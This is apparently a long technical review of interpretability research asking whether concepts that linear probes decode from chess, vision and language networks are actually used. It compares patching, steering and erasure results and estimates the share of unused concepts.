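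Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and the effects of patching varied a lot between the groups. In one group, the opponent's fourth move captures the piece that made the third move. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect there. In another group, the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, and the same patch had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only the second group could conclude that Leela doesn't use the fifth move.

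In 609 puzzles with two good lines, Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network uses future moves to choose between lines, though Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In these studies, the opponent's moves are the best candidate for information that a chess network encodes but doesn't use. Cruz found that probes could decode where the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, land. But when no other move landed on the same squares, patching those squares had no significant direct effect on the correct move. Jenner and colleagues had already found that the second move's square was much less important than the third's.

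This result could have several explanations even if Leela does use the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's move is usually obvious in their puzzles. If so, the same reply may be best in both the original and the altered position, and patching one into the other would not test whether Leela uses it. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move look worse, so the move's probability should not be expected to fall. A better test would change the encoded reply to one that refutes the first move and check whether Leela becomes less likely to choose that move. Cruz adds that patching may miss information spread over many parts of the network.

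### Forgotten puzzles

In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied planning in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) cite that work and Jenner and colleagues' as evidence that learned planning affects what a network does, then ask whether a computation that affects the output also determines it.

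They extracted a choice of move from every layer of the same Leela network using the logit lens, which removes everything later layers would add and passes the result to the policy head. Du (2023) had applied the logit lens to the Go program Leela Zero in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how the program reads ladders, but only to measure how much the layers' predictions differ.

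In a tournament between Leela's layers, the next-to-last layer reached a rating of 1,670 and the full network 2,268. Yet in some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first and the full network doesn't. Filtering the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. To exclude lucky guesses by an early layer, Sandmann's team kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when shown the position before that move.

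In one forgotten puzzle, Black wins by giving up a rook with check. The probability of this move is 88% at layer 10, 61% at layer 13 and 12% in the final output, where two safe rook moves rank higher. The value head predicts a 97.9% chance that Black wins from the position after the sacrifice.

This is typical of the forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. In 97.0%, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's choice.

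| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| median probability of the solution, next-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| median probability of the solution, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| average predicted chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| average predicted chance of winning, after the solution's first move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

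The probe for the third move is less accurate on forgotten puzzles, but probes on untrained networks also score lower on them, so the encoding may not be much weaker.

In forgotten puzzles, future moves can still be decoded and still affect the network's output. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move more than 95% of random-square patches did. This held in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. In the 2,068 of these where the next-to-last layer ranked the correct move first, they cut the single attention-head connection that Jenner and colleagues had found. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. A second head, in layer 13, partly backs up the first. Cutting the connection in both heads raised the figure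 to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for cutting the strongest other connection in each.

Leela sometimes plays a different move even when probes can decode the winning continuation. In these cases, cutting the connection also makes the correct move less probable in the final output, so the future moves do affect the output. Something else outweighs them, as a outweighed b in the 3a + b example.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, and the network overrides it only in the next step, which processes each square separately. But the final layer also corrects many mistakes, since the next-to-last layer ranks the correct move first in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles.

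Leela's training doesn't reward the wrong move either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average. Search also corrects most of these errors in normal play. When the engine examined 2,048 positions per move, it found the solution's first move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles.

### Steering Leela towards riskier moves

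Because Leela so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favour safe play. They tested this with concepts from Stockfish 8, the engine that supplied many of the concepts in the AlphaZero study. For each legal move m, they calculated Δc_m, the change in the concept's value that the move would cause, and averaged these changes using the network's move probabilities π(m):

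Δc = Σ π(m) Δc_m.

A positive average for own king safety, for example, means the network tends to choose moves that make its king safer. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for creating threats and exposing the opponent's king declined.

To steer Leela, the researchers calculated the gradient of Δc with respect to the activation at a chosen layer, the direction in which a small change increases Δc fastest. They averaged this gradient over squares and positions to get one 768-dimensional direction for each concept and layer, then added or subtracted a multiple of it from the activations on all 64 squares. They tested this on 10,000 general puzzles, of which Leela normally solves 88.6%. They chose the strength and sign on a random half of the puzzles,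 measured the result on the other half, and repeated this over 200 random splits.

Steering Leela at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats worked best, raising the solve rate to 92.4%. At one fixed strength, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it.

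The control was 50 random directions of the same length, put through the same procedure. Steering with three of the four safety concepts (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the exposure of the opponent's king) did substantially better than steering with random directions, with best solve rates between 91.8% and 92.4%. Steering with the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%. Weakening that preference directly was the least effective of the four interventions, which fits poorly with the simple explanation that Leela gives too much weight to its king's safety.

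Many other concepts also beat the random directions. Captures, checks and sacrifices make up 98.3% of the first moves in forgotten puzzles, so any direction that favours such moves might help, even if it is unrelated to safety. Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes these moves from the alternatives. Concepts that did this better also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for the best solve rate. But the same three safety concepts improved play by more than this relationship predicted, while own king safety only slightly exceeded the prediction.

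The general puzzles raise another doubt about the explanation. The best setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles, while about 240, nearly half, had no earlier solution to restore. Forcing moves work much more often in chess puzzles than in ordinary games, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve more puzzles for that reason alone.

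The timing of the effect is more direct evidence for an override. Steering at layer 2 was almost as effective as steering at layer 13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that early steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. So the early change had mostly weakened whatever the final layer does against the correct move.

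### Why steering by gradients doesn't test a probe

These experiments don't show that Leela uses an encoded concept of "opponent threats". The steering directions come from the network's move probabilities, not from its encoding of the concept. Since Stockfish fixes each Δc_m, the gradient is

∇Δc = Σ Δc_m ∇π(m).

Each ∇π(m) is a direction that changes the probability of move m. Stockfish's concept only determines the weight of each direction. Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step along it must change the network's move preferences, whether or not the network encodes the concept.

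The network with two coordinates makes this easy to see. Let its activation be h = (a, b), and suppose it must choose between a capture and a quiet move. It plays the capture with probability σ(a), so b has no influence. Suppose also that b encodes the opponent's threats perfectly, and that the capture reduces those threats by 2 while the quiet move leaves them unchanged. If we count a reduction as positive, the average change is Δc = 2σ(a), and its gradient is

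(2σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), 0).

The steering direction lies entirely along a, at a right angle to the probe's direction, (0, 1). Steering changes the probability of the capture without changing b, and would have the same effect if b encoded nothing. For any other concept that the two moves change by different amounts, the gradient would also lie along a, in either the positive or negative direction.

The random-direction control doesn't solve this problem, because a gradient, unlike a random direction, is chosen for its effect on the moves. The control shows only that disturbing Leela by the same amount is not enough to raise the solve rate. A closer match would be a fake concept that gives every move a random value, with a steering direction calculated in the same way. The comparison with the other Stockfish concepts partly meets this need, because their directions are gradients too. It suggests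 that a preference for safety is more relevant to these puzzles than most other preferences, but it still concerns Leela's move preferences rather than what it encodes.

Sandmann and colleagues say that they measure preferences instead of probing for concepts, and they chose Stockfish's terms because nobody knows how Leela represents safety. Their steering results therefore can't be treated as a test of which of 31 decodable concepts the network uses. The strength of an effect, such as the weak one for own king safety, doesn't show whether the network uses an encoded concept.

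The Othello experiments avoid this problem. Nanda and colleagues found their directions by training a probe to recognise the board, without considering which moves the network would choose. This did not guarantee that adding a direction would change the moves, let alone produce the legal moves on the edited board. The limitation is that the network was always likely to use the state of the board, which is essential to predicting legal moves. Many of the chess concepts in the AlphaZero study, such as having both bishops, could plausibly go unused.

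None of the studies described here takes a full list of chess concepts and erases or steers the direction such probes find for each one. To do this, researchers could fit a probe for each concept at every layer, then remove the concept with LEACE or shift the network's activations along the probe's direction. They would also need a matched control, measurements at both the policy and value heads, and positions where the concept should matter.

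## Decoding and intervening at the same place in language and vision models

Outside games, several studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared probes and interventions at the same layer, token or feature of a network. They often find that a concept is easiest to decode in one place, while changing the activations has the most effect in another. Sometimes this happens because the network doesn't use what the probe decodes, and sometimes because the probe and the intervention target different things.

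### A count that moves between tokens

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in images containing between 1 and 10 of them. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and, at every layer, computes an activation for each patch and for an extra token called CLS. The final CLS activation determines the answer. After training, the network counted the shapes in test images with 100% accuracy.

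The researchers then took an image of two objects, erased one object to make a second image, and copied the activation at a single token from one run into the other. In the middle layers, they could change the answer by copying the activation of the object that appears in both images. Copying it from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. This was surprising because copying the activation would change nothing if it described only that object. Linear probes for the total were inaccurate on object tokens at these layers.

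| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the total | Patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | middle | low but rising | yes |
| object | final | above 90% | no |
| CLS | middle | about 90% | no |
| CLS | final | above 90% | yes |

The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation: the middle layers move information about the count from the object tokens to CLS. Changing an object token in the final layers is too late because the information has already moved, while changing CLS in the middle layers is too early because later layers are still adding information from the unaltered object tokens. The failed patch to CLS therefore doesn't show that the network leaves the count stored there unused.

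The object tokens are the better example of information that can be decoded but isn't used. A probe can still recover the count from them after the last layer, where they cannot affect the answer because the classifier takes only the CLS token as input. It is less clear whether their count goes unused one or two layers earlier. The background tokens also hold a decodable count by then, so replacing one object token leaves many copies intact.

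The middle-layer tokens may carry a rough signal that the image contains other objects, rather than the exact total. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from a three-object image into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A probe trained to predict the exact total could easily miss such a signal.

### A perfect probe for something else

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report what looks like a more extreme mismatch. They studied Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles text and images as tokens from one vocabulary. They computed the direction from its average image token to its average text token, then deleted this direction from the activations while the model solved text-only puzzles.

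Deleting it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on puzzles that ask whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, but raised accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions by 5.6 points. On the navigation puzzles, deletion at layers 6 and 7 lowered accuracy by 20.8 and 21.2 points, deletion at any layer before 5 lowered it by at most 6.0, and deletion at layer 20 did not lower it. A linear probe, however, scored 100% at all 32 layers.

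The probe only had to tell navigation prompts from logic prompts, which use different words, so its score isn't evidence that most layers hold a concept they don't use. Zhang and colleagues say that the score can't be used to locate spatial information. The mismatches they report in two other models, BAGEL and Qwen3-VL-8B, rely on the same task. A more relevant probe used only navigation puzzles and predicted whether the route ends ahead of or behind the start. It scored 84.2% at layer 5, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

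The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Chameleon-7B started at 42.0% on a yes/no question, which is worse than guessing, and fell to 14.4%. Some of the loss probably comes from the model no longer giving a usable answer.

In the same study, a probe of the model Emu3 predicted whether the route ends ahead of or behind the start with 90.4% accuracy, but Emu3 solved only 12% to 18% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the position but fails to use it. However, the probe was most accurate at the embedding layer, before the network could have worked out the route, so it probably relied on cues in the wording.

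### Which parts of a truth probe matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) began with a probe direction that affects behaviour. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A direction in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, and deleting it changed 18.1% of the answers.

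They asked which parts of this direction were responsible, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and this dictionary had 16,384. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active with strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

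w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

The researchers ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to a small change in fᵢ. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. They then removed sets of 16 features.

| Removed from the activation | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
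| features high on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| features closest to the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| features with the greatest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe had little effect because closeness doesn't account for how active a feature is (fᵢ). A feature that is rarely active contributes almost nothing to the probe's score or the model's answer, however well its direction matches the probe's. The most effective set came from a method that uses both closeness and activity, and it shared only 3 of its 16 features with the set closest to the probe. Combining the probe's weights with the activations therefore gave a good indication of what the model uses.

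The random features are a weak control, since removing them barely changes the activation. The second and third rows give a stronger comparison. The features closest to the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both lists, yet removing those closest to the probe changed half as many answers. The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested somewhat larger sets on the other. Removing features high on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing features high only on the probe's list changed 8.5%.

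Removing the features that ranked high on both lists also made the model more inclined to answer "False" rather than more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

### Accurate directions that steer badly

Steering experiments give many more examples of directions that decode a concept accurately but have weak effects. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated the two groups on questions it wasn't trained on. The difference between the groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding this difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and make up more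 answers.

Adding another direction worked better, reducing made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. The researchers built it from the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and confident ones, such as "The". It also separated real from invented things, yet it was nearly perpendicular to the first direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. In an activation of 2,304 numbers, many directions can separate the same two groups, so the failure of one is weak evidence that the others would fail.

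*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B when it receives conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The direction that best separated the cases at layer 12 steered the model only weakly and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four probes, one for each conflict, gave much better control. The study also shows that steering scores need checking against the output text, because at one setting the model appeared to comply in 27.6% of cases but 98.3% of its outputs were stuck in loops.

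A small example shows how a perfect probe can give a useless steering direction. Let c be a concept equal to +1 or −1, let n be independent noise, and let the activation and output be

h = (c + n, n), y = h₁ + h₂ = c + 2n.

The output y depends on c. The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise and leaves exactly c. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount, so y doesn't change. Deleting the probe's direction doesn't change y either. Someone who tried only these two interventions would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use c.

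The probe's weights can be used to read the concept, but they don't show how the activation changes when the concept does. When c goes from −1 to +1, the activation moves along (1, 0), and adding that direction does change the output. LEACE would also give the right answer here, because it removes c from the first entry and leaves y = 2n.

### Three conditions for steering

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of steering a language model into three factors. For a small step along a direction v, the change in the total probability of words that express a concept is approximately

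σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv).

The vector Jv lists how much the step changes the score of each possible next word, and r has a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviation σₚ and the correlation Corrₚ are both weighted by the model's current word probabilities p.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the direction changes word scores. The second, responsiveness, depends on the context. If the concept's words have a total probability of q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001. The third, alignment, measures whether the step raises the scores of the right words. In tests on 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the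 concept.

These factors help explain why the best place to read a concept may be the wrong place to change it. In one example, Shafran and Geva give the model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and steer it towards "green". The last word has over three times the capacity of earlier words, but its alignment is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect is therefore 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last word.

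*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that steering works best for concepts that the model's output layer can already read from the layer where the researchers intervene. Across 13 families of concepts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between this readability and steering success was 0.86. Other concepts were present in the activations, but steering had no effect on them, possibly because later layers must transform those concepts before they can affect the model's choice of word, and a shift along one direction doesn't produce the pattern those layers act on.

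Shafran and Geva also tried to repair weak probes by training new ones using only directions to which the output is sensitive. Average detection accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the steering score rose by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with the other two models in between. Since the models and concepts were the same, the original probes' weaker results do not show that the concepts were unused. The stronger results don't prove that the models use the concepts either, because the researchers chose the directions partly for their effect on the output, as with gradient steering in Leela.

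### What successful and failed steering can show

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that makes a model call one tool instead of another from a list of 15. Part of this direction raises the score of the new tool's name, so a successful switch might reveal nothing about how the model chooses. When the researchers removed that part, steering kept most of its effect at certain earlier layers but lost nearly all of it at the last layer. Steering with the full direction worked best at the last layer, but those earlier layers provide better evidence about the choice of tool.

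Galeone and colleagues' own success is open to the same objection. They stopped Gemma from wrapping JSON in a code fence by adding the output weights for an opening brace and subtracting those for the fence. This worked on every query, and none of 100 random directions had any effect. But a direction designed to raise one symbol's score and lower another's will affect which one appears. A direction fitted to activations with and without the fence was nearly perpendicular to the one they used.

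*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the OLMo model along a direction taken from a probe. At one strength, this raised the measure for a category of story events labelled "social" by 23.70 points compared with a random direction, and steering the other way lowered it by 17.78. The random direction lowered the measure by 6.58 points compared with no steering. That change is too small to explain the effect of the probe's direction, though a single random direction gives a poor idea of how much the effects of others would vary.

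Testing a direction only by adding more of it can miss a large effect that appears when the direction is deleted. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues deleted the direction between text and images at layer 8, and accuracy on puzzles about coloured objects fell by 75.7 points, one of the largest effects in their study. When they strengthened the direction or added a constant amount of it at the same layer, no task changed by more than 1.2 points. They suggest that the model already uses the signal about as much as it can, so adding more doesn't help.

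### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching can also make the opposite error, as the first section's example with a disconnected and a dormant direction showed. A simple network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda use in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* makes it easy to follow both their argument and the reply to it. The network turns an input x into an activation and then copies it to the output:

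h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Patching the value from x = 5 into the run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two entries, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output rises from 1 to 5, as it would if the input had changed. But the first entry has no connection to the output. The patch works by carrying information from the first entry into the second, which affects the output but is zero on every ordinary input.

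Part of each transformer layer expands the activation into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it again. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list shrinks from 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the result, though the activation can still vary along them with the input. A search for directions that have the desired effect when patched can combine one of these with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that such combinations probably exist in most of these steps that lie between two parts of a network communicating a feature. They think this could explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

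To test for the illusion, they split the direction into a disconnected part, which cannot affect the next step, and a part that can, then patch along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, they conclude that it depended on the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can also fail this test. In the simple network, the third entry plainly carries the signal. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. This is 20% of the full effect, so the third entry would count as an illusion under this test.

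This calculation seems to depend on the vector's length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their point, but here it removes the discrepancy. The test still cannot distinguish the two, because the network has only one output and the rescaled patch also gives 5 when it starts from the misleading direction.

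Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The model's task is to complete a sentence with one of two names, and it normally chooses correctly 91.6% of the time. Patching the supposedly illusory directions changed the name as intended in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that they often achieve much higher rates in their own work, such as 85% in another model.

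But a patch can change both names' scores substantially without changing which one ranks first. In the case described earlier, patching one direction nearly halved the gap between the two names, while patching the layer's complete activation widened it.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary with the input in directions that later steps ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually lie partly along such directions. They regard the effects of patching these directions as facts about how the network works. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything the network could do with its activations. To find out whether the network uses a concept on ordinary inputs, a researcher also needs to check that the patched activation resembles one the network produces without patching. In the simple network, (3, 2, 1) fails that check because the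 network always produces zero as the second entry.

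## What share of decodable concepts is unused

To estimate how many decodable concepts a network leaves unused, we need a list of concepts that a probe can decode and the result of a reliable intervention on each one. Most studies of game-playing networks report only probe results, so nearly all the usable counts come from language models.

### Counting the concepts tested so far

In the table, a concept is undetermined if nobody intervened on it or if the result has another plausible explanation.

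| Study | Tested | Decodable | Shown used | Shown inert | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues, chess | 209 | no count | 0 | 0 | all |
| Tomlin and colleagues, Go | 34 | no count | 0 | 0 | all |
| Lovering and colleagues, Hex | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Nanda and colleagues, Othello | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Jenner and colleagues and Cruz, future chess moves | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
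| Elazar and colleagues, visible words, last layer | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Elazar and colleagues, masked words, last layer | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE, visible words | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The chess and Go probing studies report scores on a continuous scale, with no cut-off for when a concept counts as decodable, so the number of decodable concepts can't be counted from them. The studies in the first three rows cover 252 concepts, but none of these studies altered the network's activations to test whether it uses the concepts.

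The Othello concept whose use is undetermined is "just flipped", which overlaps with who owns the disc. The four future moves are the second to the fifth. The third and fifth affect Leela's choice in at least some puzzles, but the evidence is inconclusive for the second and fourth, which are the opponent's replies. In the masked-word experiment, it is undetermined whether dependency labels are used, because removing them erased the whole activation.

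Two kinds of result don't belong in the table. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela with 31 chess concepts but trained no probes for them, so nobody knows how many are decodable. The random letter that Ravichander and colleagues inserted into strings was useless by design, so including it would only reflect the experimenters' choices.

None of these studies of chess, Go, Hex and Othello shows a concept to be both decodable and unused. Hardly anyone has tested for such concepts, though, so this isn't evidence that they are rare.

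### Two in six

The BERT experiment with visible words is the only row with any inert concepts. Suppose we treat its six properties as a random sample. If the true share of inert properties is p, the share p̂ observed in a sample of n will usually satisfy

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is the set of all values of p that satisfy this condition. For 2 in 6, it runs from about 10% to 70%.

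Even this range is too narrow, because the six properties are not independent. Phrase starts and phrase ends are closely related, as are the fine and coarse parts of speech. If we merge each pair, one of the remaining four properties is inert, and the interval runs from 5% to 70%. In the masked-word experiment, none of the five properties other than dependency labels is inert, and the interval runs from 0% to 43%. Estimates for the same properties in the same layer of BERT therefore differ considerably depending on whether the word it has to predict is masked.

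### A list of 108 arithmetic concepts

A much larger study, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), examined arithmetic in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added and multiplied numbers from 0 to 99. The 108 concepts studied include the operands, their digits, the carries, the partial products and simple properties such as whether the answer is even. The study examined five layers of each model at the equals sign just before the answer, and used only problems that the model had answered correctly.

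A concept counted as decodable if the average activations for its different values differed along at least one direction by more than they did after the labels were shuffled. Concepts were decodable in 1,445 of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. Another 155 had too little data to test, so only 20 failed the test.

This is an easy test to pass. A concept passes if the averages differ by more than chance, even if a probe can't predict the concept on new problems. With thousands of problems, a very small difference could be enough.

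The researchers then fitted shapes, such as circles and helices, to the activations. They replaced the part of each activation that lay along the shape's directions with its average, which removes the differences between values there. For comparison, they did the same along five random sets of directions of the same size. They called a concept causally active if removing it changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than the average random removal did. A drop of 0.5 in that score multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 0.6 if the other scores stay the same.

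Kumar, Prasad and colleagues fully tested 1,330 combinations and found that 42% were causally active and 58% weren't. These combinations are far from independent, since the same concept appears at several layers and under three ways of preprocessing the activations. They therefore resampled whole concepts, which gave a 95% interval of 37% to 47% for the active share. Treating all 1,330 as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 39% to 44%.

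The 58% figure is the closest to a measured rate, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of decodable concepts that go unused. Only 46 of the 108 concepts were eligible for the full test, because it required a list of related concepts. The excluded concepts include parity and magnitude, which a model may need less when adding two numbers. The test also required the activations to form a sufficiently clear shape.

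Without preprocessing, 479 of the 1,445 decodable combinations reached the full test. If 58% of those were inactive, the inactive share of all 1,445 could be anywhere from 19% to 86%, depending on how many of the other 966 were inactive.

The intervention also removes only part of what the probe finds: at most five directions, while the probe finds a median of nine. It lowered the models' accuracy by 7.7 points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing everything the probe found. Some concepts counted as inactive might therefore have counted as active if more directions had been removed. The control has the opposite effect, making concepts more likely to count as active, because removing random directions barely changes the activation.

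It is also hard to tell which concept an intervention removes. Across models and tasks, 78% to 91% of concept pairs shared directions more closely than chance. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7, so removing one of these concepts may remove much of the other. The researchers addressed this by deleting the directions of related concepts and fitting the shape again. They classified a shape as the concept's own only if the evidence for it grew stronger. Only 253 of the 1,330 combinations met this criterion, but 59% of those were also inactive, so overlap between concepts doesn't seem to explain the high overall rate of inactivity.

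A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparable study of a game-playing network, though it may have missed one.

### Correcting for wrong verdicts

Intervention tests can wrongly classify concepts as used or unused. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction also applies to estimates of the share of unused concepts.

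Let sensitivity be the chance that the test calls an inert concept inert, and specificity the chance that it calls a used concept used. The test's "inert" verdicts then include both correct and mistaken ones:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

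Nobody has measured these error rates for these interventions, so the values below are illustrative assumptions. They show what the true share would be if the observed share were one third, as in BERT, or 58%, as in the arithmetic study.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share if one third observed | True share if 58% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 6% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 27% | 76% |
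| 0.5 | 0.9 | 58% | above 100% |

A test with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 would classify at most half the concepts as inert, even if all of them were. An observed share of 58% is therefore hard to reconcile with those error rates.

For BERT, the most likely error is that iterative projection removed too much and made unused properties look used. That would lower sensitivity and mean the true share of unused properties is higher than one third. But the rerun with LEACE, a more precise method, supports three of the four findings that a property is used, all except the one for named entities.

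Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, the upper end of BERT's interval rises from 70% to 100%, and the lower end falls from 10% to a negative number, which we would have to set to zero. Under these assumptions, the BERT experiment is compatible with any share from 0% to 100%.

### How the threshold, layer and output change the count

The arithmetic study shows how much a count can depend on the threshold. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues report separate results for twelve core concepts, six for each task. Of the 337 combinations with these concepts, 54% were inactive at the threshold of 0.5 and 80% at a threshold of 1.0. In multiplication, removing the last digit of the answer lowered the correct answer's score by an average of 0.78 more than the random control did in GPT-J, 0.82 more in Pythia and 0.40 more in Llama. This concept would count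 as used in two of the three models at a threshold of 0.5, in all three at 0.3 and in none at 1.0.

The layer matters at least as much. This table shows the average change in accuracy on addition, in percentage points, after the researchers removed everything the probe found for a core concept.

| Layer | GPT-J | Llama | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −15.6 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
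| 14 of 28, or 16 of 32 | −53.0 | −28.3 | −47.3 |
| 20 of 28, or 24 of 32 | −17.1 | −6.4 | −19.1 |
| 24 of 28, or 28 of 32 | −12.2 | −15.3 | −29.5 |

The core concepts were decodable in 179 of 180 combinations without preprocessing. Yet removing them from layer 4 or 8 of Llama did not change its accuracy on addition, possibly because later layers can still fetch the operands from earlier in the prompt and don't need the information already at the equals sign. The share of concepts that would appear unused therefore depends on the layer tested, from almost all at layer 4 to almost none at layer 16.

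Any single figure therefore needs a rule for combining layers. The share will be high if a concept counts as unused when it has no effect in at least one layer, because most concepts probably have such a layer, and much lower if the concept must have no effect in any layer. The second rule is closer to what people usually mean by a network ignoring a concept, but it requires more tests, and a single false "used" result in any layer can change the outcome.

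The number of unused concepts can also depend on which output is measured, since a chess network's policy and value heads may use different concepts. The arithmetic study measured the correct answer's score and the model's accuracy, and it notes that a shape may be used for other outputs.

### Which concepts the share describes

Even a perfect test of whether a network uses a concept would not settle which concepts to test. Researchers usually choose concepts they expect to matter, such as the terms of Stockfish's evaluation function or the patterns in guides to Hex. A network trained to win probably leaves a smaller share of these unused than it would of a broader list.

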